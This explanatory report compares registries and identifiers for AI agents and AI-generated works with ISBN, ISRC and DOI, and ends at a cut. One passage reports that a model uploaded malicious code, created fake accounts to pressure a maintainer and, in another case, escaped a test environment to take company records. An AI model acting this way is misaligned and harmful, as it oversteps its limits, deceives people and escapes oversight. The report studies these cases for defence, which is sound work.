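ANS uses the term "Registration Authority" for the body that handles applications. Several could operate side by side, so its role is closer to that of a registration agency such as Crossref. An application goes through six steps:

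1. Wayfare sends the agency its domain, the version number, a display name, at least one address where the agent takes requests, and a certificate request containing its public key. The private key never leaves Wayfare.
2. The agency gives Wayfare a random code to publish in its domain's records or on its website. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
3. The agency downloads any descriptive files that the application points to and checks their hashes.
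4. The agency obtains two certificates. A public certificate authority issues one for the domain, of the type that ordinary websites use. A private authority issues the other for the full ANS name, because industry rules forbid public authorities to certify names in that form.
5. The agency adds the registration to a public log that allows additions but no changes or deletions.
6. Wayfare installs the certificates and adds a few lines to its domain's records, which show other agents where to connect and where to find the log entry.

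The agency's part should typically take under two minutes. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, GoDaddy automatically checks the domain and adds the new records for domains it holds, while customers of other companies have to add the records themselves. This gives people who run agents a small reason to move their domains to GoDaddy.

The log's software computes a hash for each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains for the whole log. The operator signs and publishes that value. Changing an old entry would change the final value, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy could detect the change. To prove that Wayfare's entry is in the log, the operator only has to supply the neighbouring hash at each round of pairing. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

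If one organisation runs both the agency and the log, it could forge an entry with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues therefore propose publishing the log's final value on an outside ledger, which would stop the operator from backdating or rewriting entries. But the log would still preserve any false statement in Wayfare's original application.

### Looking up an agent

Another company's agent that wants to use Wayfare's assistant reads the domain's records and picks the newest version listed for a protocol it can use. It then decides how much to verify. Bronze, the lightest check, is the one a browser makes of a website's certificate. Silver also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in Wayfare's domain records, which could expose a certificate that a public authority had issued to the wrong party. Silver works only if the domain's records are signed, which ANS does not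 require. Gold adds a check of the log.

The tier describes what the client checked, so the same agent can be Gold to one client and Bronze to another. If the client can't reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who blocked access to the log could therefore weaken the check.

When Wayfare's assistant visits the booking site, it presents the certificate for its ANS name and proves that it holds the matching key. The site can then identify the company, its agent and the agent's version. A separate delegation token carries Priya's permission to book.

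### A fake supplier that passes every check

Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and has a valid website certificate for it. ANS alone would not stop this attacker, because the minimum registration requires only a domain, a version, an address and a key, and the attacker has all of them. The agency would issue the certificates and log the entry, and the payment agent's checks could succeed up to the Gold level.

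A registrant can add stronger evidence, such as a certificate that names its organisation, or its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies. Both are optional, so the payment agent's owner would have to require them. The owner could also keep the supplier's real domain on file and refuse to pay anyone else. An ordinary website certificate would then be enough to expose the fake, and ANS would mainly add a history of the supplier's agent versions.

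The basic checks show that a registrant controlled a domain and a key, and declared a certain version on a certain date. The registrant may have bought the domain under a false name, and the agent may also deceive users or perform badly. GoDaddy has nevertheless introduced "ANS-verified" badges to help people recognise trusted agents, and people are likely to mistake them for a mark of quality, as they do with DOIs.

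In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, makes the stronger claim that ANS lets any business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version and whether its ownership or software has changed. But a new version enters the log only when the operator reports one. The system's monitors compare an agent's public records and descriptions with the log, so they would miss a change to the model behind them. Courtney and colleagues list proof of what software is running as future work.

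Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name unchanged, and nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's own products. ANS monitors check for a change in the domain's registered owner. If the supplier bought the whole company that owned the domain, the registered owner would stay the same and the company would still pass the domain check.

Huang and colleagues proposed testing whether agents can do what they claim. If an agent claimed it could judge whether a text was positive, negative or neutral, the registry would send it a text with a known answer. A random guess would be right one time in three, so the registry would need to send many texts. An agent guessing at random would get ten in a row right about once in 59,000 attempts. But an agent built to cheat customers could still answer every test correctly.

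The 2026 version of ANS leaves it to outside auditors and rating services to provide evidence of an agent's competence and conduct. An ANS entry can link to an auditor's report, but the sample entry also lists a software inventory that the registrant issued itself. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) complains that claims about what agents can do are often self-declared. The paper promotes its own registry, which would test the claims and put the proof on a blockchain, but the complaint applies to ANS's basic registration.

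### New versions and revocation

If a certificate is about to expire and the software hasn't changed, Wayfare renews the registration and the agency repeats the domain check. If Wayfare changes the software, it has to register a new version, which gets a new name, identity certificate and log entry. If version 1.0.1 turns out to be faulty, Wayfare registers the old software again as 1.0.2 and revokes 1.0.1.

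GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes an earlier design in which the certificate for an agent's old version became void as soon as a new version appeared. Courtney and colleagues let both versions stay active and set no deadline for retiring the old one. This spares customers a sudden disruption, but a version with a known security flaw can keep a valid certificate until its operator revokes it or it expires.

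The agency must revoke a registration when control of the domain changes. It also does so if the domain check keeps failing, for example because the domain has lapsed. The public revocation lists should show a revocation within five minutes. Courtney and colleagues do not list cheating customers as a reason for revocation. Outside monitors can report an agent whose live records differ from the log, but the agency may act only when several monitors agree and its own check confirms the problem. It then tells directories to hide the agent, a step it can reverse. This procedure does not affect a swindler whose records match the log. Courtney and colleagues leave the rules for disputes to a later paper.

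### Certificates that expire and names that last

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for website certificates through the CA/Browser Forum. Under those rules, a public certificate issued since 15 March 2026 can last at most 200 days. The limit was previously 398 days and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Certificates are short-lived because they link a key to whoever controls a domain now, and that link can become false without anyone noticing, for instance if a thief copies the key. Expiry limits the damage, so a thief who copies a key on the day of issue can use it for up to 200 days under today's limit and up to 47 days under the 2029 limit. An ISBN or a DOI can last permanently because it records that somebody once assigned a number to an item, which remains true.

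ANS certificates expire, but the log keeps every name and its history, so an investigator could look up an agent that shut down years ago. The 200-day limit doesn't apply to the private certificate for the ANS name, and the sample registration lasts seven months.

Expiry also removes registrants who have disappeared. A publisher can keep unused ISBNs for 20 years, but an abandoned agent's registration lapses unless someone renews it. Renewal proves little about honesty, though, because a fraudster can automate it as easily as anyone else. If an honest operator forgets to renew, other agents may refuse to connect.

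### Five other directories

Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compare five other approaches in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*. Some of these researchers work at Cisco, which helped found one of the five, the AGNTCY directory.

The MCP Registry lists MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in 2024. The registry therefore covers software that agents use rather than the agents themselves. An A2A Agent Card is a file on an operator's own website that describes an agent and how to connect to it using Google's A2A protocol. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a directory in which an organisation manages its agents. The AGNTCY directory spreads its records over many servers. The NANDA Index points to records called AgentFacts, which contain signed claims about agents.

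| Registry | Who gets an entry | Checks | What someone can withdraw | Whose word the record rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Anyone who controls a domain | Control of the domain and key | The certificates, but not the log entry | The registrant's, apart from the domain |
| MCP Registry | Anyone with a GitHub account | The account, plus the domain if the name uses one | The listing | The publisher's |
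| A2A Agent Cards | Anyone with a website | Only the website's certificate | The card, by its operator | The operator's |
| Entra Agent ID | An organisation's own agents | The organisation's access rules | The agent's access | The organisation's |
| AGNTCY directory | Publishers who sign their records | The signature, and whether the record has changed | Little, because other servers may hold copies | The signer's |
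| NANDA Index | Agents with AgentFacts | Signatures on the claims | Individual claims, by their issuers | Whoever signed each claim |

Entra Agent ID offers the strongest control because the organisation that keeps the directory can also cut off an agent's access. It is useful within that organisation but of little help to a booking site that deals with strangers' agents.

The AGNTCY directory binds identifiers to records most strongly. Each identifier is a hash of its record, so a changed record gets a different identifier. NANDA can spread responsibility among several signers, such as an auditor for security and a customer for performance, so users have to decide which signers to trust.

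### Entries and adoption in late 2026

The MCP Registry has the largest public count. It listed 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026, according to gentic.news' *MCP Hits 10K Servers* (2026). Eleven days later, Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026) counted 22,561 servers across the major registries after removing duplicates. If both figures are right, the official list was missing more than half of the known servers, so a server's absence from it is weak evidence against that server. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and a charter published by Model Context Protocol (2026) in April gave no date for the full release.

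ANS seems to be much smaller. GoDaddy publicised the addition of 20 agents that it had generated from online shops on its own platform, which it probably wouldn't have done if thousands were joining. There is no central list of A2A cards to count, and Entra's entries are in each organisation's own directory.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took on ANS on 10 November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The specification now consists of seven documents, which the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still labels as drafts. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review had found in June that the sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration.

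The foundation also hosts AGNTCY, whose first members included Google Cloud and Oracle, according to APMdigest's *Linux Foundation Welcomes the AGNTCY Project*. In May the foundation added DNS-AID, which helps agents find one another through domain records without a central registry (Linux Foundation, 2026). These projects overlap but are not mutually exclusive, and AGNTCY's directory already supports ANS.

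The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has received ANS and a rival called DNSid as Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse within six months and are not standards. Identity Digital (2026), a domain company, submitted DNSid in June. DNSid is narrower than ANS and covers only which party is accountable for an agent. GoDaddy and Identity Digital both earn money from domains, so both would gain if every agent needed one. *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026) describes a separate system, also called ANS, whose names begin with agent:// instead.

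Governments have done less. San Francisco's city government hosts a list in the MCP Registry's format that includes Amazon's servers. Courtney and colleagues read too much into the EU's AI Act and a US request for public comments on agent security when they argue that both point toward compulsory agent identity. The article of the Act they cite covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which an on-screen notice can do without a registry.

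### Malicious packages and lapsed domains

The MCP Registry does little checking before it lists a server and relies on removing bad ones afterwards. Users can flag spam, malicious code or imitations of legitimate services, and maintainers can then block the entry and remove it from public view (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The registry holds only descriptions of the programs, which are stored in public software libraries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, so it depends on those libraries to catch malicious code.

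Both libraries have a history of abuse. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on an npm package called postmark-mcp, which used the name of the email company Postmark but had no connection to it. Fifteen versions worked normally, but the next had an extra line of code that secretly sent the package's author a copy of every email it handled. The author deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept running. ANS would have required the author to register the new version, which would have passed its checks.

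Attackers also take over names that other people have made trustworthy. In May 2022 an attacker bought the lapsed email domain of the person who maintained ctx, a Python package that had not been updated for years. The attacker used the domain to reset the maintainer's PyPI password and uploaded versions that stole users' credentials. PyPI removed them ten days later. In September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of chalk, debug and other very popular npm packages into giving up a login, and the malicious versions were removed in about two hours. Popular packages have many people watching them, but an agent that serves 40 small firms is more like ctx, with few people watching it.

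ANS is vulnerable to the same trick because its names are based on domains. Someone who buys a lapsed domain could register a new version of the agent that previously used it. The agency must revoke the old registration if it notices that the provider has changed. But Courtney and colleagues expect rating services to attach an agent's reputation to its domain, so a service that missed the change would give the new agent the old one's good record.

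### When an agent does the registering

AI models have themselves put malicious code into public software systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that in another test the same model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model set up these shell registrants without a human accomplice.

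Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed a registry in which users register their agents and decide which other agents may contact them. They assume that only verified humans can register agents, and they rely on an outside identity service to confirm that each user is a person. They call this assumption crucial because the registry's integrity depends on preventing agents from registering other agents without human oversight.

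Registering an agent with ANS does not require a human. Huang and colleagues expected some applicants to be automated systems, and the software tools for the 2026 version reduce registration to a single command, which an agent can run as easily as a developer can. An agent with access to money could also buy the domain. Even if a registry checks for a human at sign-up, an agent that later obtains that person's login could register more agents under their name.

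On 30 October 2026 an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment took records in bulk from a sales tool at WorkOS, which sells login software. CircleID reports that WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher read the company's first notice and came forward. A registry would have helped only if the agent had presented a certificate. An intruder has no reason to present one unless the system requires it. If the sales tool had required one and the agent had escaped with its owner's keys, the certificate might have let it in, but WorkOS would have known whom to contact.

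## Labels and identifiers for AI-generated works

An AI agent with a private key can prove who runs it by signing a random number. A song or picture can't do this, so its identification has to accompany it or come from its contents. The supplier can declare that AI made the work, the software that made it can attach a signed record to the file, or anyone with the file can compute a code from it.

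### Two labels for recordings

The music industry relies on declarations. On 10 July 2026, IFPI, RIAA and six other organisations announced two voluntary labels for tracks, according to IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). "AI-Generated" means that generative AI produced all or the primary portion of a recording's creative elements. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) gives as examples a lead vocal or key instrumental performance generated by AI, and a track made entirely from a prompt. "AI-Assisted" means that people performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments, and AI supplied some other expressive elements. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* describes the proposed icons as an upper-case "AI" for AI-Generated and a lower-case "ai" for AI-Assisted.

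Suppose the singer Ada Finch adds AI-made strings to a song that she and her band perform. Under the scheme, the track is labelled AI-Assisted. If an AI voice replaces hers, the label becomes AI-Generated, even though the band is still playing. If a chatbot writes the words and tune and Ada and her band perform them, the track needs no label, because the scheme doesn't cover lyrics or composition. It doesn't cover music videos or cover art either. Apple Music's own tags cover composition, artwork and video as well as the track. Record labels and distributors apply these tags, according to MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting*, and Apple plans to make them compulsory for new deliveries.

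The industry labels will travel in the metadata, which is also how false artist names reach Spotify. IFPI's announcement describes no check on the supplier's declaration and no penalty for a false one. The fraudster who put an AI song on Ormella's page would probably not have labelled it. A track without a label could therefore be human-made, or it could be AI-generated and come from a supplier who ignores the scheme or lies.

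### Losing a place in the charts

On 30 July, IFPI (2026) published principles for official music charts under which AI labelling can affect whether a recording is included. Chart compilers must leave out a recording made with generative AI if they have reason to believe it fails any of six conditions. The recording must be substantially human-made, the AI service must be authorised and lawful, and streaming services must tell listeners about the AI in line with the law or industry labelling standards. The other conditions concern chart manipulation, copyright and similar laws, and the terms of the AI service. IFPI applied the principles to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working with 24 national charts to extend them. Neither group includes the charts of the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan.

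On 25 August, ARIA (2026) announced that wholly AI-generated tracks would be ineligible for its charts from the one dated 31 August, and that it would use the July definitions to distinguish them from AI-assisted ones. Under those definitions, an AI lead vocal is enough to make a track AI-Generated, so an Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", with AI-generated vocals and drums, should be ineligible. *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026) reported the same day that the cover had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 and peaked at number two.

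McGuirk quotes ARIA as also requiring that "humans wrote the song". If a chatbot wrote a track's words and tune and a human sang it, the track could therefore correctly go unlabelled and still be ineligible.

The supplier that asks for a track to enter the chart also provides the information about it. Under the charts code that ARIA (2026) published on 24 August, suppliers must act honestly, take reasonable care that their information is accurate and answer ARIA's questions. ARIA can drop a track if its supplier won't help. The code names no detection software or other test for AI. ARIA only has to "reasonably" consider that a track is not substantially human-created, which is much easier than proving that the supplier lied.

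A track that ARIA finds ineligible can lose its chart positions retrospectively, along with its gold or platinum accreditation and any number-one award. For a more general breach of the code, ARIA can suspend the supplier's requests to enter other tracks. A serious or repeat offender can lose access to the charts until it shows it is fit to return.

These penalties matter to a label with a hit, but they would not have mattered to Michael Smith, who spread his bots' plays over hundreds of thousands of songs to avoid notice. The code imposes no fine, and a penalised track can go on earning royalties. The track also keeps its ISRC, even though ARIA both runs the charts and handles ISRC applications in Australia.

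A supplier can contest an exclusion by giving details of how the track was made. The dispute goes to a committee of senior executives from ARIA's member companies, who normally have 48 hours to reply, and anyone who doesn't reply is treated as accepting the recommendation. ARIA's board then makes the final decision. Committee members can't vote on a dispute their own company brought, and board members can't rule on a track their own company is affiliated with. But an independent producer still has to persuade executives of rival companies, in confidential proceedings, that a human made the record. Saved recording sessions would probably be the best evidence, but a musician who records at home may not have kept them.

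### Spotify's badge for invented artists

In the summer of 2025 a generative AI project called The Velvet Sundown passed itself off as a human band and drew millions of streams within weeks, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles like this. The badge concerns only the artist's public identity, so a real singer who releases wholly AI-made songs under her own name and photograph doesn't get one, though she can disclose how she made them through a separate feature, AI Credits.

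Artists on Spotify can declare themselves AI Personas, and Spotify also reviews profiles whose names and images appear to present a photorealistic AI-generated person. If Spotify applies the badge, the artist can disclose or appeal. Listeners can tap the badge to see whether the artist or Spotify made the decision.

The badge is stronger than the July labels because Spotify doesn't depend on the artist's word. But artists have little incentive to be honest. By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its recommendations whether they declare themselves or Spotify identifies them, so an artist who declares loses that audience immediately, while one who lies loses it only if Spotify notices. Spotify is also starting its reviews with profiles above certain audience thresholds. These include most of the profiles that listeners visit, but a scheme like Smith's, with few plays on each song, could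 stay below the thresholds.

### AI use in scholarly records

Crossref plans to let publishers record how authors used AI. *Schema 5.5 now available* describes the record format Crossref released in 2026, which can show that one person both collected the data and edited the text. The announcement mentions no field for AI. *Building Better Connections* says version 6.0 will accept free-text statements, including disclosures of AI use, but gives no release date.

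Free text is easy for publishers to supply because journals already print such statements, but it is harder to use. One author might write that a chatbot corrected the English, and another that it drafted the discussion section. Both statements would go in the same kind of field, so a database would have to interpret the wording to separate them. A missing statement also doesn't show that the authors didn't use AI. Crossref's draft rules for members mention recording AI use only as an option for publishers.

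The same draft cites guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) against AI authors, on the grounds that an AI tool can't answer for the work, declare a conflict of interest or agree to a licence. The rule keeps a person's name on every paper, so that someone can be asked about it. It also leaves the declaration of AI use to the person with the most to lose from admitting heavy use. The publisher passes that declaration on to Crossref, so the reader gets it third-hand.

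### A signed record inside the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called Content Credentials, to a picture, video, sound file or document. The software that made the file declares its origin, instead of the person who uploads it.

Suppose the publisher Marsh Lane asks an AI image service, Easel, for a picture of a fox to put on a book cover. Easel adds a record to the file in four steps:

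1. It writes a list of statements, such as that a generative AI model created the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture's data, leaving out the part of the file where the record will go.
3. It puts that hash and the hashes of the statements into a short document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate. It can also have an independent service confirm the time of signing.

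Anyone can then recompute the hashes and check the signature. If someone repaints the fox or moves the record to a different picture, the hash no longer matches. If Marsh Lane crops the fox in a program that follows the standard, the program writes a new record and signs it with its own key. The new record contains a new hash, a note of the crop, and Easel's record as the history of the original. The file keeps its history through later edits as long as every program that changes it follows the standard.

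The signature belongs to the maker of the software or camera. Since version 2.0 of the standard, released in 2024, the signature has identified the product that made the record, not the person using it. A separate statement can name the creator, in this case Marsh Lane, but it is optional.

Anyone can generate a key and sign a record, but checking software will flag a signer it doesn't recognise. To be recognised, a company must show, through the conformance programme C2PA began in 2025, that its product follows the standard and protects its keys. It can then get a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The programme examines applicants far more closely than ISRC agencies do, but it checks only the product's engineering, not individual pictures.

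### Revoked keys, stripped records and false statements

If a key leaks or a product proves faulty, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, and verification software can check with the authority whether a certificate has been revoked. A photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III camera could blend in an image without credentials and then sign the result. In 2025, Nikon suspended its certificate service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of photographers who had never exploited the flaw.

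Checking when a work was signed can keep honest work valid after a key is stolen. If a thief copied Easel's key in June and Easel revoked its certificate from then on, the fox that Easel signed in May would still pass verification. This doesn't help with a flaw that was there from the start, as in Nikon's case, because a forgery could have been signed as early as a genuine photograph.

A certified product can also sign a statement that is true but misleading. If someone uses a certified camera to photograph Easel's fox on a good screen, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph.

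Most records are probably lost without any fraud. Many websites compress uploaded pictures and discard the attached data, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's data. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of its origin. So a missing record is not evidence that a person made the picture.

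The standard offers a partial remedy. Easel can hide a watermark in the fox that leads to a copy of the record in an online database, so a checker can recover the record after a website has stripped it. But somebody has to run the database and decide who may add to it, which brings back much of the registry work that the signed file was supposed to avoid.

### A code that anyone can compute

ISO published the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) as ISO 24138 in 2024. Anyone with a file can compute its code using free software, so no agency needs to issue one. Two people who run the same version of the software on the same file get the same code.

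A full ISCC combines several shorter codes. One comes from the title and description, if there are any, another from how the work looks, sounds or reads, and a third from the file's raw data. The last is a hash of the exact file.

For a picture, the software works out the second of these by shrinking the image to 32 by 32 grey pixels and taking 64 measurements of the pattern of light and dark. It writes a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for each of the others. If Marsh Lane halves the size of the fox and saves it in another format, nearly all the measurements stay on the same side of the median, so the new code might differ from the old one in two places out of 64. A code for an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The hashes of the two fox files have nothing in common, so someone who compares the full codes can tell that the files hold the same picture but are not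 identical.

Content codes computed from the audio would have helped DVRST's label find stolen copies of "Close Eyes", because almost identical recordings get almost identical codes, whatever ISRCs they carry. Users still have to choose how close a match must be, since a loose limit would treat different photographs of the same building as the same image.

An ISCC doesn't show who made a work, who owns it, which copy came first or whether AI was involved. A thief who computes the code of a stolen song gets the same code as the band. The software also processes a photograph of a fox the same way it processes Easel's picture. To link the code to a person, someone has to publish a claim alongside it, and readers have to trust whoever made the claim.

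### Provider and content numbers in China

Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI services to put a hidden label, which is close to an identifier, in the metadata of the files they generate. The labelling measures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies, also require a label that people can see or hear on many kinds of output. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the hidden label's format.

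| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Whether the work is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI service's provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's number for this item |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes it |
| PropagateID | The platform's number for this item |

If Easel operated in China, the fox's file would contain Easel's code and a number Easel had chosen for the picture. An ISRC similarly has one part for the registrant and one for the item. Under the guide to provider codes, a company's code is built around its existing national registration number, so the authorities can trace the company without setting up a new registry. The measures don't create a public register where a reader could look up the picture's number.

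Platforms must check the files that users upload. If a file contains the hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that the work is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader says they used AI, the platform describes the work as possibly AI-generated. With neither, if the platform detects signs of AI, it describes the work as suspected to be AI-generated. This is a sensible way to combine weak evidence, because viewers can see how sure the platform is.

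However, the provider's number is easy to copy. The standard reserves space for data that would protect the label against tampering, but doesn't require providers to fill it. A rival could put Easel's number on a fake, or a user could delete the label, though the measures forbid both. Users can ask a service for files without the visible label. The service must then make them accept responsibility for labelling and keep a log of the recipients for at least six months.

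### The European marking duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. The duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. An amendment, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. The same amendment postponed most of the separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

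The EU AI Act requires the mark to show that the work is artificial. Unlike China's rules, it doesn't require the mark to name the provider or number the item, so a compliant mark might not help anyone trace Easel. The Act also allows for the limits of the technology and exempts systems that only assist with standard editing.

The providers carry this duty. Organisations that publish the results have a narrower duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Act exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a publisher like Luminary Books could probably release thousands of AI-written guides in Europe without a visible label. The text's hidden mark might be lost in typesetting.

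The Commission's voluntary code of practice generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking (Faegre Drinker, 2026). This makes sense because websites strip attached records more easily than they remove watermarks. Signing such a code does not create a presumption that a company meets the law, according to the amendment's preamble in the version published by the Council of the European Union (2026).

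Fines for breaching the marking duty can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, and now for somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 staff, the lower of the two figures is the ceiling. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office enforces the duty. It can order access to the system, search business premises, question staff and fine a company for giving it false information. Crossref and IFPI have no comparable powers over their registrants. But the AI Office's powers work best against a company with a known address. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may be able to switch off the marking, and the resulting picture will contain nothing that identifies a provider to fine.

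### Detection software

Detection software needs no cooperation from the maker of a work, so it can test a declaration or look for undeclared use of AI. Deezer already uses it to find AI-made tracks among its uploads. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), the Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin trained software to tell real recordings from versions reconstructed by AI, and it was right 99.8 percent of the time. They warned against trusting that figure because simple changes to the audio could defeat the software, and it performed poorly on audio from AI models not used in its training.

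Even at the laboratory error rate of 0.2 percent, software would wrongly flag about 180 of the human-made tracks that reach Deezer on a busy day. It would also miss about 180 AI tracks, most of which would have had few plays anyway. Wrongly flagging a musician's work is the more serious error if the song is then deleted.

Text detectors have improved considerably. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on writing of many lengths and kinds. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates near zero. It was also the only one that could limit false positives to 0.5 percent without missing much AI text. Even with a 0.5 percent false positive rate, a detector run on one day's new Crossref records could wrongly flag up to 185 papers.

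Detectors also don't match the music industry's definitions well. Software that recognises wholly AI-made songs may not be able to determine whether a human sang the lead over AI drums, which is what ARIA needs to know. Even a correct result doesn't show who made the track, or whether a named singer agreed to it. Detection works best for choosing which suppliers to question. A distributor could compare each customer's declarations with the detection results for all their uploads. A customer with 400 of 500 tracks flagged and no AI labels would give it much more reason to ask questions than a guitarist with one flagged track.

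## How the cases compare, and which safeguards carry over to AI

A distributor that compares its customers' declarations with the results of detection software is testing their word. Most registries never do this.

| System | Who gets an identifier | What the issuer checks | What someone can withdraw | Whose word the record rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISBN | Publishers, including authors with one book; in China, only licensed publishers | Location and publishing plans | The supply of new numbers | The publisher's |
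| ISRC | Owners of recordings, often through a distributor | A complete form and no earlier prefix | In Japan, the prefix; on IFPI's online service, the database entry | The registrant's |
| DOI (Crossref) | Organisations that produce scholarly or professional material | The application, past expulsions and sanctions law | The right to register more | The member's |
| Proposed agent IDs | Each running copy of an AI system | Whatever the deployer chooses | The agent's access to the deployer's service | The deployer's |
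| Agent Name Service (ANS) | Anyone who controls a domain | Control of the domain and key | The certificates, but not the log entry | The registrant's, apart from the domain |
| Music industry AI labels | Recordings that suppliers choose to label | Nothing in advance | Chart places, where a chart uses the labels | The supplier's |
| Content Credentials | Files from participating products | The product's engineering | The product's certificate | The product maker's |
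| ISCC | Any digital file | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody's, because anyone can recompute the code |

The AI systems improve on the older ones mainly by letting strangers test more for themselves. A shop can check that an agent holds the right key, and anyone with a picture can recompute its ISCC. But these tests don't cover what fraudsters usually lie about, such as who owns a song or what an agent will do with a customer's money.

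An ISBN agency can only stop supplying new numbers, because bookshops don't check with it whether old ones are still valid. Software, however, can check an AI agent's certificate every time the agent connects, so revoking the certificate can take effect within minutes.

### What stopped each abuse

Looking up an identifier in its register shows whether it was invented, provided that the register is complete. Crossref tells authors to check a doubtful journal this way by pasting the DOI into a new browser tab instead of clicking on it, probably because a dishonest website can display one address and link to another. Check digits did not stop forgers, who can calculate them.

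A reader can catch a copied identifier by comparing the record with the item. If the identifier is tied to a private key, a copy is useless to an agent that can't sign with that key. Neither safeguard protects a recording if a shop accepts the ISRC in a file without checking the audio.

Application forms and tick boxes did little against false registration. Springer Global Publications got through Crossref's application checks, and a tip from an outsider exposed it. Checks worked better when they required more than the applicant's word. Crossref won't transfer a journal title without the previous publisher's permission, and ANS won't register a domain that the applicant doesn't control.

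Outsiders exposed the false references in Crossref's citation records by comparing the records with the published papers. Vetting the publishers had not prevented the false references, and digital signatures would have covered them along with the genuine ones. Spotify's notices to named artists can stop false credits on songs if the artists read them.

Checking items one at a time doesn't catch shell registrants. Crossref took up to 43 months to expel the companies connected to OMICS, and later required suspected affiliates to prove they were independent. A limit on what each account can earn, like Deezer's, would have forced Michael Smith to run far more than 10,000 bot accounts to earn the same amount.

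### Ten minutes a check

Crossref checks organisations when they join but leaves them to write their own records, because checking every record would take far more work. As a rough estimate, if each check took ten minutes, checking all 25,000 members would take about 4,200 hours, which two people could do in a year. Checking the 180 million records that Crossref held in March 2026 would take 30 million hours, a year's work for more than 14,000 people.

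The ten minutes per check is an assumption, but there are about 7,200 records for each member however long a check takes. The gap is even wider for new registrations. Checking 200 new members a month would take about 33 hours, while checking 37,000 new records a day would keep about 770 people busy every day. Records would also need continual rechecking, because publishers can change them after they pass. Publishers have updated the records of more than 80 percent of the works registered between 2013 and 2020.

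Software could do some of the checking. Crossref has considered having programs read the full text of papers and remove any part of a record that they can't verify. It has no plans to do so, because the results may be unreliable, using the papers may cause legal problems, and it could become less clear that publishers are responsible for their own records.

Vetting the registrant takes little work because one decision covers thousands of records, and it gives the registry someone to hold responsible. But it usually happens before the registrant has done anything, so a publisher can pass and later start padding its reference lists.

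Sampling would be a reasonable compromise. Checking ten random records from each member would take about 42,000 hours, or 20 people for a year. If a quarter of a member's records were false, the sample would include at least one about 94 percent of the time. If only one in a hundred were false, the chance would be under 10 percent. Sampling would therefore usually catch a publisher that falsifies many of its records but miss one that occasionally adds a false author.

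The same arithmetic favours vetting the companies that run agents. The travel company Wayfare might start three million helper agents in a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take half a million hours. Somebody has to vet Wayfare instead, and vet it again after it has been running agents for a while.

### An order from an unfamiliar agent

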